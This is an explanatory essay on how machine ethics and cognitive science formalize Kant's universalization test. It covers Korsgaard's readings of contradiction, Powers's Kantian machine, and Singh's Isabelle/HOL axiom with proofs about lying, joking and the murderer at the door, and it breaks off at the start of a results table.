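# Computational Models of Universalization: How Machine Ethics and Cognitive Science Formalize "What If Everyone Did That?"

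## What must a program know before it can ask "what if everyone did that?"

Universalization means judging an action by what would happen if everyone did it or felt free to do it. The question comes up most naturally when one person's act makes no difference. One missed vote almost certainly won't change a national election, and a public park can spare one handful of flowers, but many people think "What if everybody did that?" is a fair reply in both cases. Immanuel Kant turned a version of this question into the basic principle of morality in 1785. Rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by rules and the rules by their results, ask a different version.

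Two groups of researchers have tried to make the question computable. Machine ethicists want to build artificial agents that can reason about what is required and what is forbidden. One of them, Thomas Powers, proposed a Kantian machine in 2006, and others have since encoded Kant's test in formal logic. Cognitive scientists have written equations to predict which acts ordinary people will call wrong. In both fields, someone has to give the program a lot of information before it can universalize anything. The easiest way to see how much is to follow one example from start to finish.

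### Kant's test and the false promise

Kant asks whether a man who needs money may promise to repay a loan, knowing that he will never be able to and that nobody will lend to him without the promise. The case appears in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785; English translation at Project Gutenberg).

Kant applies his test to the man's *maxim*, the principle he would be acting on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives maxims a standard form, "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. Here A is falsely promising to repay, C is being short of money, and E is getting the cash. Two people who do outwardly the same thing for different ends are acting on different maxims.

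Kant's *Formula of Universal Law* requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal law. He also words it as a law of nature, which makes it easier to picture. In one of his examples, a man who is short of money considers making a lying promise to get it. If his maxim were a law of nature, everyone short of money would make such a promise. Kant argues that nobody in this universalized world would believe the promises, and people would laugh at them as "vain pretences". The man cannot will that world and also will to get his money by promising.

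Kant holds that one must reject the maxim because it could not be a universal law, not because of any harm it does to the liar or to other people. He admits that a liar may lose people's trust, and that this may be a prudent reason for honesty, but he sets prudence aside. The maxim is consistent on its own, since people do lie for money and some of them get it. The contradiction appears only when the man tries to combine his maxim with everyone else adopting it.

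### Three readings of "contradiction"

Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sorted existing interpretations of the contradiction that arises from universalizing a maxim into logical, teleological and practical ones.

On the logical reading, the universalized act is inconceivable. Promising is a practice, and practices disappear when everyone breaks their rules, so the man has to imagine making a promise in a world without promises. This reading works well for acts that depend on conventions but badly for acts that depend only on the laws of nature. Korsgaard's example is a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. We can conceive of a world where every parent does this, because killing would still be possible there.

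The teleological reading starts from natural purposes. If promising exists to create trust, universal false promising contradicts that purpose by making promises a poor way to create trust. Kant similarly argues against suicide that self-love exists to preserve life, so a law of nature by which self-love destroyed life would contradict itself. Korsgaard objects that the agent may not care about the purpose in question. Someone who wants to die doesn't need a working instinct of self-preservation, and can will its disappearance without contradicting anything else he wills.

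Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which the contradiction concerns the agent's own purpose. The man wants cash, and a lying promise gets it for him only because lenders believe promises. In the universalized world they don't, so he wills both an end and a world in which his chosen means cannot achieve it. This *practical contradiction* arises for acts that work only because most people refrain from them.

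The practical reading also covers some acts of violence. Suppose a job candidate plans to murder a rival. If murder were the standard way of getting jobs, the winner would be the next victim, and wanting a job includes wanting to keep it. The contradiction appears only once Korsgaard includes security of possession in the candidate's purpose. She concedes that killing for revenge is even harder to rule out this way. The avenger wants one death and gets it no matter how many other people also take revenge.

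Both recent attempts to write the Formula of Universal Law as a formal logic adopt this reading. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, chose it because it can condemn natural acts such as killing. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, adds that it does so without extra kinds of contradiction or assumptions about natural purposes. It is also convenient for a programmer, because the maxim already includes the purpose and the program needs no separate list of what the agent wants.

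Stapleford (2007) argues in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text than Korsgaard's, and that Korsgaard misunderstood the role of teleology. Korsgaard herself grants that Kant's language supports all three readings and rests her case mainly on philosophical grounds. The false promise, Kant's most famous example, fails the test on all three, so a program's correct verdict on it is almost no evidence of which reading the programmer has captured, and the hard cases are those that involve killing.

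### Conceiving a law and willing it

A maxim can fail the test even if a world where everyone follows it is conceivable. Kant imagines a prosperous man who decides never to help anybody. Kant says that if everyone lived this way, "the human race might very well subsist". But he argues that the man cannot will such a world, because the man will sometimes need help himself and his own law would have cut him off from it.

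The false promise involves a *contradiction in conception* because its maxim cannot hold as a universal law. The maxim of refusing to help could hold as a universal law, but a rational agent could not will it, so it involves a *contradiction in the will*. Kant attaches a different kind of duty to each contradiction. People may never make a false promise, but they only have to help others sometimes and to some extent.

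For Korsgaard, a maxim yields a contradiction in conception when universalizing it would defeat the purpose stated in the maxim, and a contradiction in the will when universalizing it would defeat a purpose that belongs to any rational will, such as being able to pursue its ends effectively. To find contradictions in the will, a program therefore needs a list of the purposes every rational agent must have, which no maxim contains. Korsgaard sketches a couple of candidates and leaves the full list as a separate topic.

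Kant's argument that people must develop their talents shows how much a program may need to know before it can universalize a maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kant describes his own version as unconvincing and rebuilds it from the further assumptions that everyone necessarily wills their own happiness, that normal happiness depends on developed talents, both one's own and other people's, and that rational agents will the necessary means to their ends. A program would need these assumptions beforehand, because universalizing the maxim of idleness does not produce them.

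### Would the world be worse?

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had never found a contradiction. He argued that Kant shows only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone adopting an immoral rule. Korsgaard replies that one could turn this into a contradiction by defining a rational being as one who opposes bad consequences. But that would build morality into the definition of rationality, and the connection between the two is what Kant sets out to prove.

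Rule-consequentialists can agree with Mill and keep their theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines the full theory as one that selects rules solely by how good their consequences are, then uses those rules to determine which acts are wrong. Anyone who doesn't need Kant's proof about rationality can use this approach, and it suits a computer well because the verdict reduces to comparing numbers.

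Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) make a simple comparison of this kind in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. They write U(n) for how well things go overall when n people do the act. They compare U(0), where everyone feels bound not to do it, with U(nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of *interested parties*, the people who would do the act if they felt morally free to. They predict that the further U(nᵢ) falls below U(0), the more likely people are to call the act wrong. They offer this as a hypothesis about how people judge, not as the correct theory of ethics. It is narrower than rule-consequentialism in one respect, because it compares only these two situations and does not search for the best possible rule.

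Their main example is a new fishing hook. Suppose a fishery can sustain seven people who use it. If three people want the hook, they can all feel free to use it without causing harm. But if ten want it, the fishery would be ruined if they all felt free to use it, so it is wrong for even one of them to start. An outcome-based model, which looks at the actual effects of one more person using the hook, would let the first fisherman use it because he catches more and nobody else catches less.

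Kantians and consequentialists both reject the false promise, but for different reasons. The lender's disbelief matters to the Kantian because it defeats the liar's own plan. It matters to the consequentialist because lenders stop making loans based on promises, which also hurts honest borrowers. In other cases the two disagree. A world in which everyone kills for revenge is plainly worse than ours, although Korsgaard allows that it is hard to find a practical contradiction in it. Conversely, suppose a shopper goes out at seven in the morning to avoid the noon crowd. If everyone with that aim did the same, the crowd would move to seven and the plan would fail, which looks like a practical contradiction. Yet nobody need be worse off, since the crowd would be no bigger than before.

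### Four steps and what goes into them

Whichever version a modeller prefers, the computation has to do four things. In the case of the loan they look like this:

1. Describe the act. A man short of money makes a lying promise in order to get a loan.
2. Extend it to others. Everyone short of money makes such promises.
3. Predict the result. Lenders stop believing the promises and stop lending on them.
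4. Evaluate the result. The lying promise no longer gets the man his loan or, for the consequentialist, people are worse off overall.

The program needs a description of the act, and usually of its purpose, in a form it can process. Singh represents a maxim as circumstances, act and goal. Olson leaves out the circumstances because a user could tailor them to get the desired verdict. In both systems a person formulates the maxim, which Olson considers a real limitation because a true but badly chosen description of a murder might pass the test. The comparison in Levine and colleagues needs only a name for the act, since it does not use the agent's purpose.

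To universalize an act, a program needs a rule for which details to keep and a way to determine who "everyone" is. In Olson's running example, Karli makes a false promise to her friend Jan. The universal law can't be that everyone makes false promises to Jan, so Olson replaces the names with variables, and the law becomes that every agent who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to some agent. Levine and colleagues need a count of people, and their model includes only interested parties, not the whole population. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but that is no objection to dentistry, because most people don't want to be dentists and things would go on as they do now if everyone merely felt free to become one.

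A program needs most of its factual knowledge to predict what would happen if everyone did the same thing. The meaning of "false promise" does not imply that lending will stop. Lending stops if people find out what everyone is doing and disbelieve promises of a kind that people generally break, and if lenders refuse money to those they disbelieve. Kant leaves most of this to the reader. Singh, in a proof about lying, writes part of it down as a "convention of trust", under which nobody will believe a given falsehood if everyone utters it. This is a *supplied premise*, a fact that the modeller enters by hand and the model does not derive. A supplied premise is one kind of *world model*, which is whatever a system uses to predict what would happen in the universalized world. The curve U(n) is another. A curve can represent where the breaking point lies, which a premise about "everyone" leaves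 out. Promising survives a fair number of broken promises today, so a program that reasons about many liars instead of universal lying has to know how many it would take to end the practice.

The last input is an *evaluation criterion*, the standard for judging the predicted world. The logical reading needs only a consistency check. The practical reading also needs the purpose from the description, and testing for contradictions in the will requires the list of purposes that all rational agents share. A consequentialist program needs a measure of welfare and a way of adding it up across people, and choosing these is a substantial moral commitment made before the program evaluates any act.

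### Writing the verdict in logic

Programs that prove their verdicts usually state them in *deontic logic*, a formal logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians modelled it on the logic of necessity, which they interpret with *possible worlds*, complete ways that things might be. Each world has certain others as its neighbours, and "necessarily p", written □p, is true at a world if p is true at all its neighbours. Deontic logic replaces the box with an obligation operator, O. The chapter *Deontic Logic* explains that the norms in force at a world determine its neighbours, so we can think of them as the worlds where those norms are followed. "It ought to be that p", written Op, is true if p holds in all of these worlds. Permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so p is permissible if it holds in at least one of them. A prohibition on false promises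 means that none of these worlds contains one. Singh uses a two-place operator, O{A|B}, for "A is obligatory in context B", which can express that someone ought to repay if he has borrowed.

These ideal worlds are quite different from the universalized world of Kant's test, where everybody who needs money lies to get it. Deontic logic by itself has no rule for inferring a prohibition in our world from a failure in that one, so the modeller has to add such a rule. Singh and Olson add the Formula of Universal Law.

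Hegel complained in 1803 that Kant's test has no content of its own, and that Kant had to assume property in order to derive a duty to respect it. One can test this complaint against a computational model by checking, line by line, how much of the verdict comes from universalizing the maxim and how much was already in the description, forecast and criterion that somebody supplied.

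## What did Powers think a Kantian machine would need besides consistency?

In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) echoed Hegel's complaint, worrying that a machine that only checked maxims for consistency might forbid nothing except the obviously contradictory ones. He suggested giving it extra rules, and he thought it might also need a logic in which new facts can overturn old conclusions.

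In *Prospects for a Kantian machine*, Powers (2006) compared three views of how Kant's test works. In the first, which he calls mere consistency, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. The second, commonsense practical reasoning, adds generalizations that have exceptions. The third, coherency, treats moral deliberation as something like belief revision, or fitting new information into what one already believes.

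### Why rules, and why this rule

Powers wants a machine that is ethical in itself, not just a tool that does good because its programmer meant it to. In the 2011 reprint of *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, he says such a machine must have something like practical reasoning. He would accept a simulacrum of ethical deliberation, since many humans may do no better.

Utilitarians carry out that deliberation by adding up the expected utility of everyone affected by each possible action and choosing the action with the highest total. Powers prefers a theory that produces rules for action, because rules are "for the most part" computationally tractable. He works with the Formula of Universal Law, Kant's first formulation of his basic principle. On a formalist interpretation, a machine could apply it as a simple consistency test on the maxim. Kant's second formulation, which forbids treating people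 merely as means, would require the machine to recognize when one person is merely using another.

Powers thinks a consistency test could sort actions into the traditional categories of forbidden, permissible and obligatory. One way to get all three is to run the test twice, once on the maxim of doing the act and once on the maxim of not doing it. If universalizing the act produces a contradiction, the act is forbidden. If universalizing the omission produces one, the act is obligatory. If neither does, the act is merely permissible.

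The false promise fails the test and is forbidden. Repaying a loan is obligatory because if every borrower who could repay kept the money to be richer, nobody would lend and there would be no money to keep. An evening walk is permissible because nothing goes wrong whether everyone takes one or nobody does. Someone has to write two maxims for every act, one for doing it and one for refraining, since people also have purposes when they refrain. If both maxims fail, the machine has to forbid and require the same act, and a consistency test cannot resolve that conflict.

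### Mere consistency

A programmer could write the false promise in *first-order logic*, the standard logic of "all" (∀) and "some" (∃). N(x) means that x needs money, F(x) means that x makes a false promise to repay, and L(x) means that x gets a loan. The constant b stands for the man in Kant's example.

1. ∀x (N(x) → F(x)). Everyone who needs money makes a false promise.
2. N(b). The man needs money.
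3. L(b). He gets his loan.

These lines are consistent. They are all true in a town where everybody short of money lies and every liar gets a loan. To find a contradiction the machine needs two more premises, with B(x) meaning that lenders believe x:

4. ∀x (N(x) → F(x)) → ∀x (N(x) → ¬B(x)). If everyone who needs money makes a false promise, lenders believe nobody who needs money.
5. ∀x (¬B(x) → ¬L(x)). People whom lenders don't believe get no loan.

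Lines 1, 2 and 4 imply that lenders don't believe the man. Line 5 then implies that he gets no loan, which contradicts line 3. A program can make these deductions easily, but it must be given lines 4 and 5 as premises. Without them, it could still reject a maxim such as "I will borrow money and not borrow it", but little else. Powers worried that this would make the test vacuous.

In 2005 Powers proposed adding "subsidiary maxims" and other "buttressing" rules, written as statements that the machine can reason from. The kind of rule added determines whether the machine still has to universalize the maxim. Lines 4 and 5 state facts, which produce a contradiction only after the machine universalizes the maxim. But a subsidiary maxim such as "I will never deceive a lender" contradicts the false promise immediately. The machine would then give the right verdict without universalizing anything,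 because its programmer had already ruled out the lie. Singh, who later answered Powers with a richer logic, used a factual rule for the premise about trust.

### Between one liar and everybody

The practice of promising can survive some cheating. Suppose a lender charges 10 euros in interest on each 100-euro loan. She breaks even if one borrower in eleven pays nothing back, because ten repayments of 110 euros cover eleven loans of 100. If she charges 25 euros, she breaks even when one borrower in five doesn't pay. She can also check people's records or ask for security. The number of liars it would take to end lending therefore depends on how much lenders charge and how they can protect themselves.

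"All" and "some" cannot express this. Line 4 covers only the case where everyone who needs money lies, so if even one of them is honest, it implies nothing about what lenders will do. If "someone" replaced "everyone" in its first half, a single liar would end all trust. Adding the fact that some liar got a loan last week would then make the machine's premises contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the consistency test would reject every maxim, including the maxim of keeping one's promises.

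The programmer needs a word like "most", and logicians have proved that no first-order formula expresses "most" for populations of every size. The programmer can write "at least ten people lie" by using ten variables and stating that they all stand for different people. But someone has to know that ten is the right number and change the formula for a bigger town.

Kant asks only about everyone, so the machine can arguably ignore the cases in between. Line 4 is true in our world and gives the needed result in the universalized one. Olson's version of the law, in which every such agent deceives some agent, also uses only the quantifiers "every" and "some." But the machine cannot derive line 4 itself. Universal lying ends lending because it far exceeds the number of liars that lenders can tolerate, and the machine has no representation of that number. Somebody has to write separate premises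 for loans, queues, taxes, and so on.

### Commonsense reasoning

In ordinary logic, which is monotonic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. In *nonmonotonic* logic, new information can cancel a conclusion that was reasonable before. Powers's account of commonsense practical reasoning in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* draws on nonmonotonic logic and cites Raymond Reiter's 1980 paper on default logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Reiter's default rules allow certain conclusions so long as they are consistent with what one knows.

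A lender might use a default rule that anyone who promises to repay will do so, unless something she knows rules it out. Anna promises to repay, so the lender concludes that she will. Then the lender learns that Anna's promise is false, and that people who promise falsely don't repay. The default no longer applies to Anna, so the lender withdraws her conclusion. She still applies it to Bram, because she has heard nothing bad about him. A few known liars therefore don't damage anyone else's credit, which is roughly what happens in real life.

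If the false promise is universalized, everyone who needs money lies. Once the lender finds this out, the default no longer applies to any of them, and if she lends only to people she expects to repay, she stops lending. This improves on checking only for consistency, because the machine has derived the collapse of trust that line 4 asserted. It still needs the default, the fact that liars don't repay, and the assumption that lenders find out what everyone is doing.

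The lender has more trouble with liars she cannot identify. Suppose a hundred people promise to repay and she knows that exactly one of them won't. Any of them could be the liar, so repayment by each applicant, taken alone, is consistent with what she knows. She can apply the default to any ninety-nine of them, but must then conclude that the remaining one is the liar. There are a hundred ways to do this, and each gives a different set of conclusions, called an *extension* in *Reasons as Defaults*, which reviews a book by the philosopher John Horty for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

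A cautious machine accepts only what is true in every extension, so it would lend to none of the hundred applicants, because each of them is the liar in one extension. A bolder machine picks one extension and turns away one applicant for no reason. A human lender would see that the risk is one in a hundred and lend to all of them. Logicians call this a version of the lottery paradox. It brings back the problem of "some", because one unidentified liar is enough to stop the cautious machine from lending to anyone.

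Default reasoning also makes moral verdicts provisional. Suppose the machine is told that the state guarantees all private loans and can afford to. Lenders no longer care who repays, so a lying promise gets the man his money even if everyone lies, and the practical contradiction disappears. But Kant allows no exceptions to this duty, so it would be odd if the duty depended on whether the machine had been told about loan guarantees. A Kantian could answer that borrowing under a guarantee is a different circumstance and belongs to a different maxim, but then whoever writes the maxim has to know that the guarantee matters.

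### Coherence

For belief revision, Powers cites *Knowledge in Flux*, a 1988 book by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. In the standard theory, a person's set of beliefs, K, includes everything that follows from them. If she learns a new fact p that is consistent with K, she adds it and draws the consequences. If K implies that p is false, she must first give up as few beliefs as she can so that K no longer implies this. In symbols, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where * is revision, ÷ is removal and + is addition.

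Suppose a lender believes that Anna promised to repay and that people who promise to repay do so. The lender infers that Anna will repay, but Anna doesn't. The lender has to give up one of her two beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors therefore ranks beliefs by their *entrenchment*, or how reluctant the person is to give them up. If the lender clearly remembers Anna's promise, she will give up the generalization and perhaps replace it with a weaker one. After enough bad loans, she may stop believing in promises altogether. This describes how a convention breaks down better than a fixed default rule can, but the modeller has to supply the ranking, which determines how many bad loans it takes.

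To use this for ethics, a machine could start with some factual beliefs and some maxims it already accepts, and check whether a new maxim fits with them once everyone adopts it. Suppose it accepts the maxim of borrowing money when a friend needs an operation, and believes that lenders would stop lending if everyone lied to them. It then tests the maxim of lying to lenders whenever it needs money. If everyone did that, the machine could not borrow for its friend. It can restore coherence by rejecting the new maxim, by dropping the maxim of borrowing for a friend, or by changing its belief and assuming that lenders would keep lending to liars.

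Kant would have the machine reject the lie. Standard belief revision would accept it, because the method always accepts the new item and drops any older ones that conflict with it. That makes sense when the new item is an observation, but not when it is a tempting maxim. The machine could then decide that lenders are gullible just to make the lie workable, so the programmer also has to stop it from changing its factual beliefs to suit its maxims.

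Even with both repairs, the result depends on the maxims the machine starts with. If they are selfish but fit together well, the machine may reject a generous maxim as incoherent. The programmer can prevent this by choosing better starting maxims and entrenching them deeply, but will then have made most of the moral decisions.

### When the search finds no contradiction

A machine that finds a contradiction can classify the maxim as forbidden. If it finds none, the maxim may be permissible, or the machine may not have searched long enough.

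A program that searches systematically through first-order proofs will eventually find a contradiction if the premises are inconsistent, by Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. If they are consistent, the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide whether every set of first-order premises is consistent. Powers' qualifier "for the most part" matters because, given unlimited time, the machine can confirm every correct verdict of "forbidden" but not every correct verdict of "permissible".

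The five lines about the loan avoid this problem because their predicates describe one person at a time, and a program can always decide whether formulas of that kind are consistent. A program cannot always do this for formulas that relate people to each other, such as "x makes a promise to y".

A program can also try to prove consistency directly, by constructing a small world in which all the premises are true. The town of successful liars was such a world. But some consistent premises are true only in infinite worlds. For example, a man might plan to pay off every loan with a later loan. If everyone did this, every loan would be paid off by a later one. Given the ordinary facts about "later than", this is consistent only if there are infinitely many loans, because in a finite world nothing pays off the last one. The machine would find neither a contradiction nor a finite example. To reject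 the plan, it would need a premise that the number of loans is finite, and first-order logic cannot express "finite" without a specific limit. The programmer would have to enter one, such as a billion loans.

A designer also has to decide how the machine should judge an act when time runs out before the search is finished. Always permitting the act will allow some acts that a longer search would have forbidden, while always forbidding it will block harmless acts whose maxims are hard to check.

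Default logic makes this harder. A default applies only if its conclusion is consistent with the machine's knowledge base, and checking that may require an endless search each time the machine uses a default. A prohibition that depends on defaults therefore loses the guarantee that "forbidden" had in ordinary first-order logic.

Even a completed proof of consistency covers only the premises someone supplied. With lines 1 to 3 alone, a program can prove that the false promise is consistent and call it permissible. In ordinary logic, adding facts can change that verdict to "forbidden" but can never change "forbidden" back to "permissible". So "forbidden" is reliable if the premises are true, while "permissible" is reliable only if the premises also include every relevant fact.

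## What can a theorem prover derive when the universal-law test is made an axiom?

Moshe Kroy made the first attempt to write Kant's test in formal logic before machine ethics existed. His partial formalization, published in *Kant-Studien* in 1976, uses the possible-world semantics of the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Kroy didn't implement it, but Lavanya Singh did in 2022, to compare it with a fuller system that adds the Formula of Universal Law to a theorem prover as an axiom.

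### Kroy's rule

As Singh describes it, the centre of Kroy's formalization is the rule that if an act is permissible for someone, it is permissible for everyone. With P for "it is permissible that" and A(x) for "x does A", one can write it like this:

∃x P A(x) → ∀x P A(x)

This rule stops people from making exceptions for themselves. If Anna may lie to lenders, so may Bram. But it doesn't settle whether they may lie, since a moral code can satisfy it by letting everyone lie or by letting nobody lie. The rule only compares different people's permissions, so applying it doesn't require imagining what would happen to lending if everyone lied. It also ignores circumstances. If surgeons may cut people open, so may everyone else, unless the programmer makes being a surgeon part of the act.

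Olson considers Kroy's formalization a version of the Golden Rule, "Don't do to others what you don't want done to yourself." Under that rule, whether an act is acceptable depends on what the agent happens to want, so someone who doesn't mind being lied to could lie freely. Kroy's formalization also leaves out the contradiction that is supposed to appear when a maxim becomes a universal law.

### Obligations in a context

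Singh's two-place operator O{A|B} comes from the *dyadic deontic logic* of José Carmo and Andrew Jones. The context, B, matters most when somebody has already done something wrong.

Suppose a borrower ought to repay her loan. It ought to be that if she repays, she doesn't apologize for defaulting. If she doesn't repay, she ought to apologize. She doesn't repay. In standard deontic logic, where O applies to one sentence at a time, the first two statements imply that she ought not to apologize, and the last two imply that she ought to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that sets of statements like this are inconsistent in many such logics, although they sound sensible together. If O instead takes two sentences, one for the duty and one for its context, the duty to apologize belongs to the context of having defaulted and the duty to repay to the context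 of having borrowed. The logic of Carmo and Jones can handle these cases, according to *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018).

Powers thought a Kantian machine might need a nonmonotonic logic. Singh also presents dyadic logic as an answer to him, because dyadic logic allows obligations to change with the context. That answers part of Powers's worry, but the prover is still monotonic.

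### The prover

Isabelle/HOL is an *interactive theorem prover*. The user writes definitions, axioms and claims, and Isabelle checks the proofs and helps to find them. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. To express deontic logic in HOL, one treats each sentence as a function that returns true or false for each possible world, and defines O as an operation on these functions. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) proves that this translation is sound and complete for Carmo and Jones's logic, and provides the first theorem prover for it. Singh's approach builds on LogiKEy, a framework for experimenting with ethical and legal theories using ordinary provers and model finders, which is set out in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019).

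Isabelle's deductions can be trusted because a small kernel checks all of them. Diekmann (2023), in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, puts this kernel at about 2,500 lines of code, compared with several hundred thousand for an automatic prover such as Z3. Isabelle accepts Z3's proofs only if the kernel can replay them. But the kernel can't check whether a premise is true or whether a definition means what its author intended. For instance, Diekmann used Isabelle to model a categorical imperative based only on the measurable results of actions, and says that this probably contradicts Kant.

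### Singh's definitions

In Singh's definitions, w is a possible world, and s and p are people.

1. A maxim M is a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G".
2. will M s ≡ ∀w (C → A(s)) w. A person wills a maxim if she does the act in every world where the circumstances hold.
3. effective M s ≡ ∀w (will M s ↔ G) w. A maxim is effective if the goal comes about when she wills the maxim and doesn't come about when she doesn't.
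4. not_universalizable M s ≡ ∀w (∀p will M p) → ¬effective M s. If everyone wills the maxim, it isn't effective.
5. well_formed M s ≡ ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))) w. The circumstances don't already contain the goal or the act.

The axiom is then:

∀M, s (∀w well_formed M s w) → (not_universalizable M s → ∀w prohibited M s w)

Under the axiom, a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalizable. This is the practical reading of Kant's test. Olson later replaced Singh's definition of effectiveness with one that mentions causes.

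Only the act takes a person as an argument. C and G are fixed sentences, and Singh's example of C is "when I am strapped for cash". "Everyone wills the maxim" therefore means that everybody makes a false promise whenever this particular man needs cash, whereas in Kant's version each person makes one when he himself needs cash.

Singh found that the axiom was inconsistent without the well-formedness condition, and gives the example "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Changing the goal shows how such maxims lead to a contradiction. Suppose the maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to turn lead into gold". Everyone obeys this maxim automatically, and the lead remains lead, so the maxim is ineffective and the axiom would prohibit it. I would then have a duty not to eat breakfast in a situation where I am eating it, but the underlying logic requires obligations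 to be possible to fulfil.

The formalization adds about 100 lines to the existing logic. Singh used Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, to check that the axiom doesn't already follow from that logic and that adding it doesn't create a contradiction.

### Why lying is prohibited

Besides the axiom, Singh's proof that lying is prohibited starts from five supplied premises:

- The maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal.
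- It is well-formed for everyone in every world.
- It is a maxim of lying, which means that the act involves knowingly uttering a falsehood and the goal requires somebody to believe it.
- The convention of trust holds: if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it.
- The circumstances hold in every world under consideration.

In the intended argument, if everyone wills the maxim, everyone utters the falsehood, and by the convention of trust, nobody believes it. The liar's goal requires that somebody does, so the goal fails, the maxim is ineffective and the axiom makes it prohibited. The universalization step establishes only that everyone utters the falsehood. The prediction that nobody would then believe it comes entirely from the convention of trust.

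Singh defends this premise as common sense, because people stop believing each other when trust breaks down. A simpler reason to accept it is that if everybody *knowingly* says a bridge is safe when it isn't, then everybody knows it isn't safe and nobody can be deceived. This reason holds even if trust doesn't break down. The false promise to a lender is different, because the lender is not one of the liars and each borrower makes a promise about his own future. The premise covers one statement that everyone makes, so it would not apply to a thousand borrowers who each say something different.

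A bigger problem with the published proof is that its steps cite neither the definition of lying nor the convention of trust, although Singh describes the proof as relying on both. Isabelle proofs list the facts used at each step, which Singh rightly counts as an advantage over systems that can't explain their verdicts. The facts listed in this proof are the structure of the maxim, its well-formedness, the fact that the circumstances hold, and the axiom.

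The definition of well-formedness explains how this is possible. In ordinary logic, C → G is false at a world only if C is true and G is false there. Under Singh's symbolic definition, a maxim is therefore well-formed only if, in every world, the circumstances hold, the agent doesn't do the act and the goal isn't achieved. If the agent never does the act, there is no world where everyone wills the maxim. The statement "if everyone wills it, it isn't effective" is then automatically true, because an "if" statement in this logic is true whenever its first half is false. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim. Nitpick's example showing that the axiom adds something to the logic has the same form, with one person in one world where the circumstances hold and both the act and the goal are false.

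Singh's explanation in words suggests a weaker condition, that neither the goal nor the act follows from the circumstances in *every* world: ¬∀w (C → G) and ¬∀w (C → A(s)). With this change, the intended argument about lying works, and it does need the convention of trust.

### Why joking is permissible

Some of Kant's critics object that his ban on lying would also ban jokes that involve saying something false. Korsgaard replied in a 1986 paper that a joke is meant to amuse and doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Singh's definition of a joke follows this reply. The act is the same as in a lie, but the goal doesn't depend on the convention of trust, since people can laugh at a story they don't believe.

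The joke might not work if everyone told it, because people tire of a joke they have heard many times. The premise "if everyone tells a joke, nobody finds it funny" is about as plausible as the convention of trust. If the programmer added it, joking would fail the test for the same reason as lying. Singh's verdict therefore depends on the programmer supplying a fact about belief but none about humour.

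The proof that joking is permissible doesn't use the axiom, which couldn't have helped because it prohibits maxims that fail the test but doesn't make those that pass permissible. The facts cited in the proof are the maxim's structure, its well-formedness and the definition of a joke. But everything used in the lying proof is also available here, including the premise that the circumstances hold, so the same steps would prove that joking is prohibited. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does, the premises about joking contradict each other or the axiom, and anything can be proved. Nitpick's consistency check doesn't rule this out, because it covers the axiom and not the premises added later for a particular case.

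A better definition of well-formedness would not be enough to distinguish lies from jokes, because the definition of willing includes the circumstances and the act but not the goal. If one man says something false to deceive his friends, and another says it in the same circumstances to amuse them, they count as willing the same thing. So if prohibiting a maxim means that people ought not to will it, prohibiting the lie also prohibits the joke.

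### The murderer at the door

In another famous case, Bill comes to your door looking for Sara, whom he plans to murder. Sara is inside. Critics say that Kant's test forbids you to tell Bill that she is out, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answer and search the house anyway.

Korsgaard answers that Bill has to hide his plans. He must suppose that you don't know who he is, so he doesn't expect you to lie. Even in a world where everyone lies to murderers, he believes you, and the lie still saves Sara. The argument applies only to a murderer who is deceiving you. If Bill announces his plans, Korsgaard thinks you should refuse to answer.

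Singh supplies three commonsense premises for this argument. First, if you succeed in protecting Sara, Bill believes that she isn't home. Second, people don't believe a statement if they think the speaker is lying. Third, if a maxim is universalized, anyone who thinks you are in its circumstances will expect you to act on it. Singh calls the third premise the heaviest assumption. It assumes that people in the universalized world know something about what everyone else is doing, which the premises about lying and joking do not.

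Isabelle then proves that the lie is permissible, but the proof uses none of the three commonsense premises. It uses only the premises that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door. Singh notes that the commonsense premises go unused because they are "not strong enough to generate a prohibition against lying to a liar."

Korsgaard gives a reason why the lie would still work if everyone told it, whereas Singh says only that the supplied facts don't show it would fail. By Singh's standard, ordinary lying would become permissible if someone deleted the convention of trust, because nothing in the intended argument would then lead to a prohibition. Failing to derive a prohibition also doesn't prove permission, since the axiom gives no conditions under which an act is permissible. The permission has to come from the two premises that the proof names, and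 neither concerns whether Bill would believe the lie. If those premises conflict, as the premises about joking seem to, any conclusion would follow from them, including a prohibition.

A permission would be more informative if it followed from a proof that the goal is still achieved in the universalized world and a rule that maxims which pass the test are permissible. The proof would then have to use the fact that Bill does not know you have recognized him, and the verdict would change if he did.

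### Eight tests

To measure how faithful the system is to Kant, Singh wrote eight tests based on moral intuition and the philosophical literature. Singh ran them on the dyadic logic without any version of Kant's law, the logic with Kroy's rule, and the logic with the new axiom, using Isabelle to search for a proof or a counterexample for each test.

| Test | Plain logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
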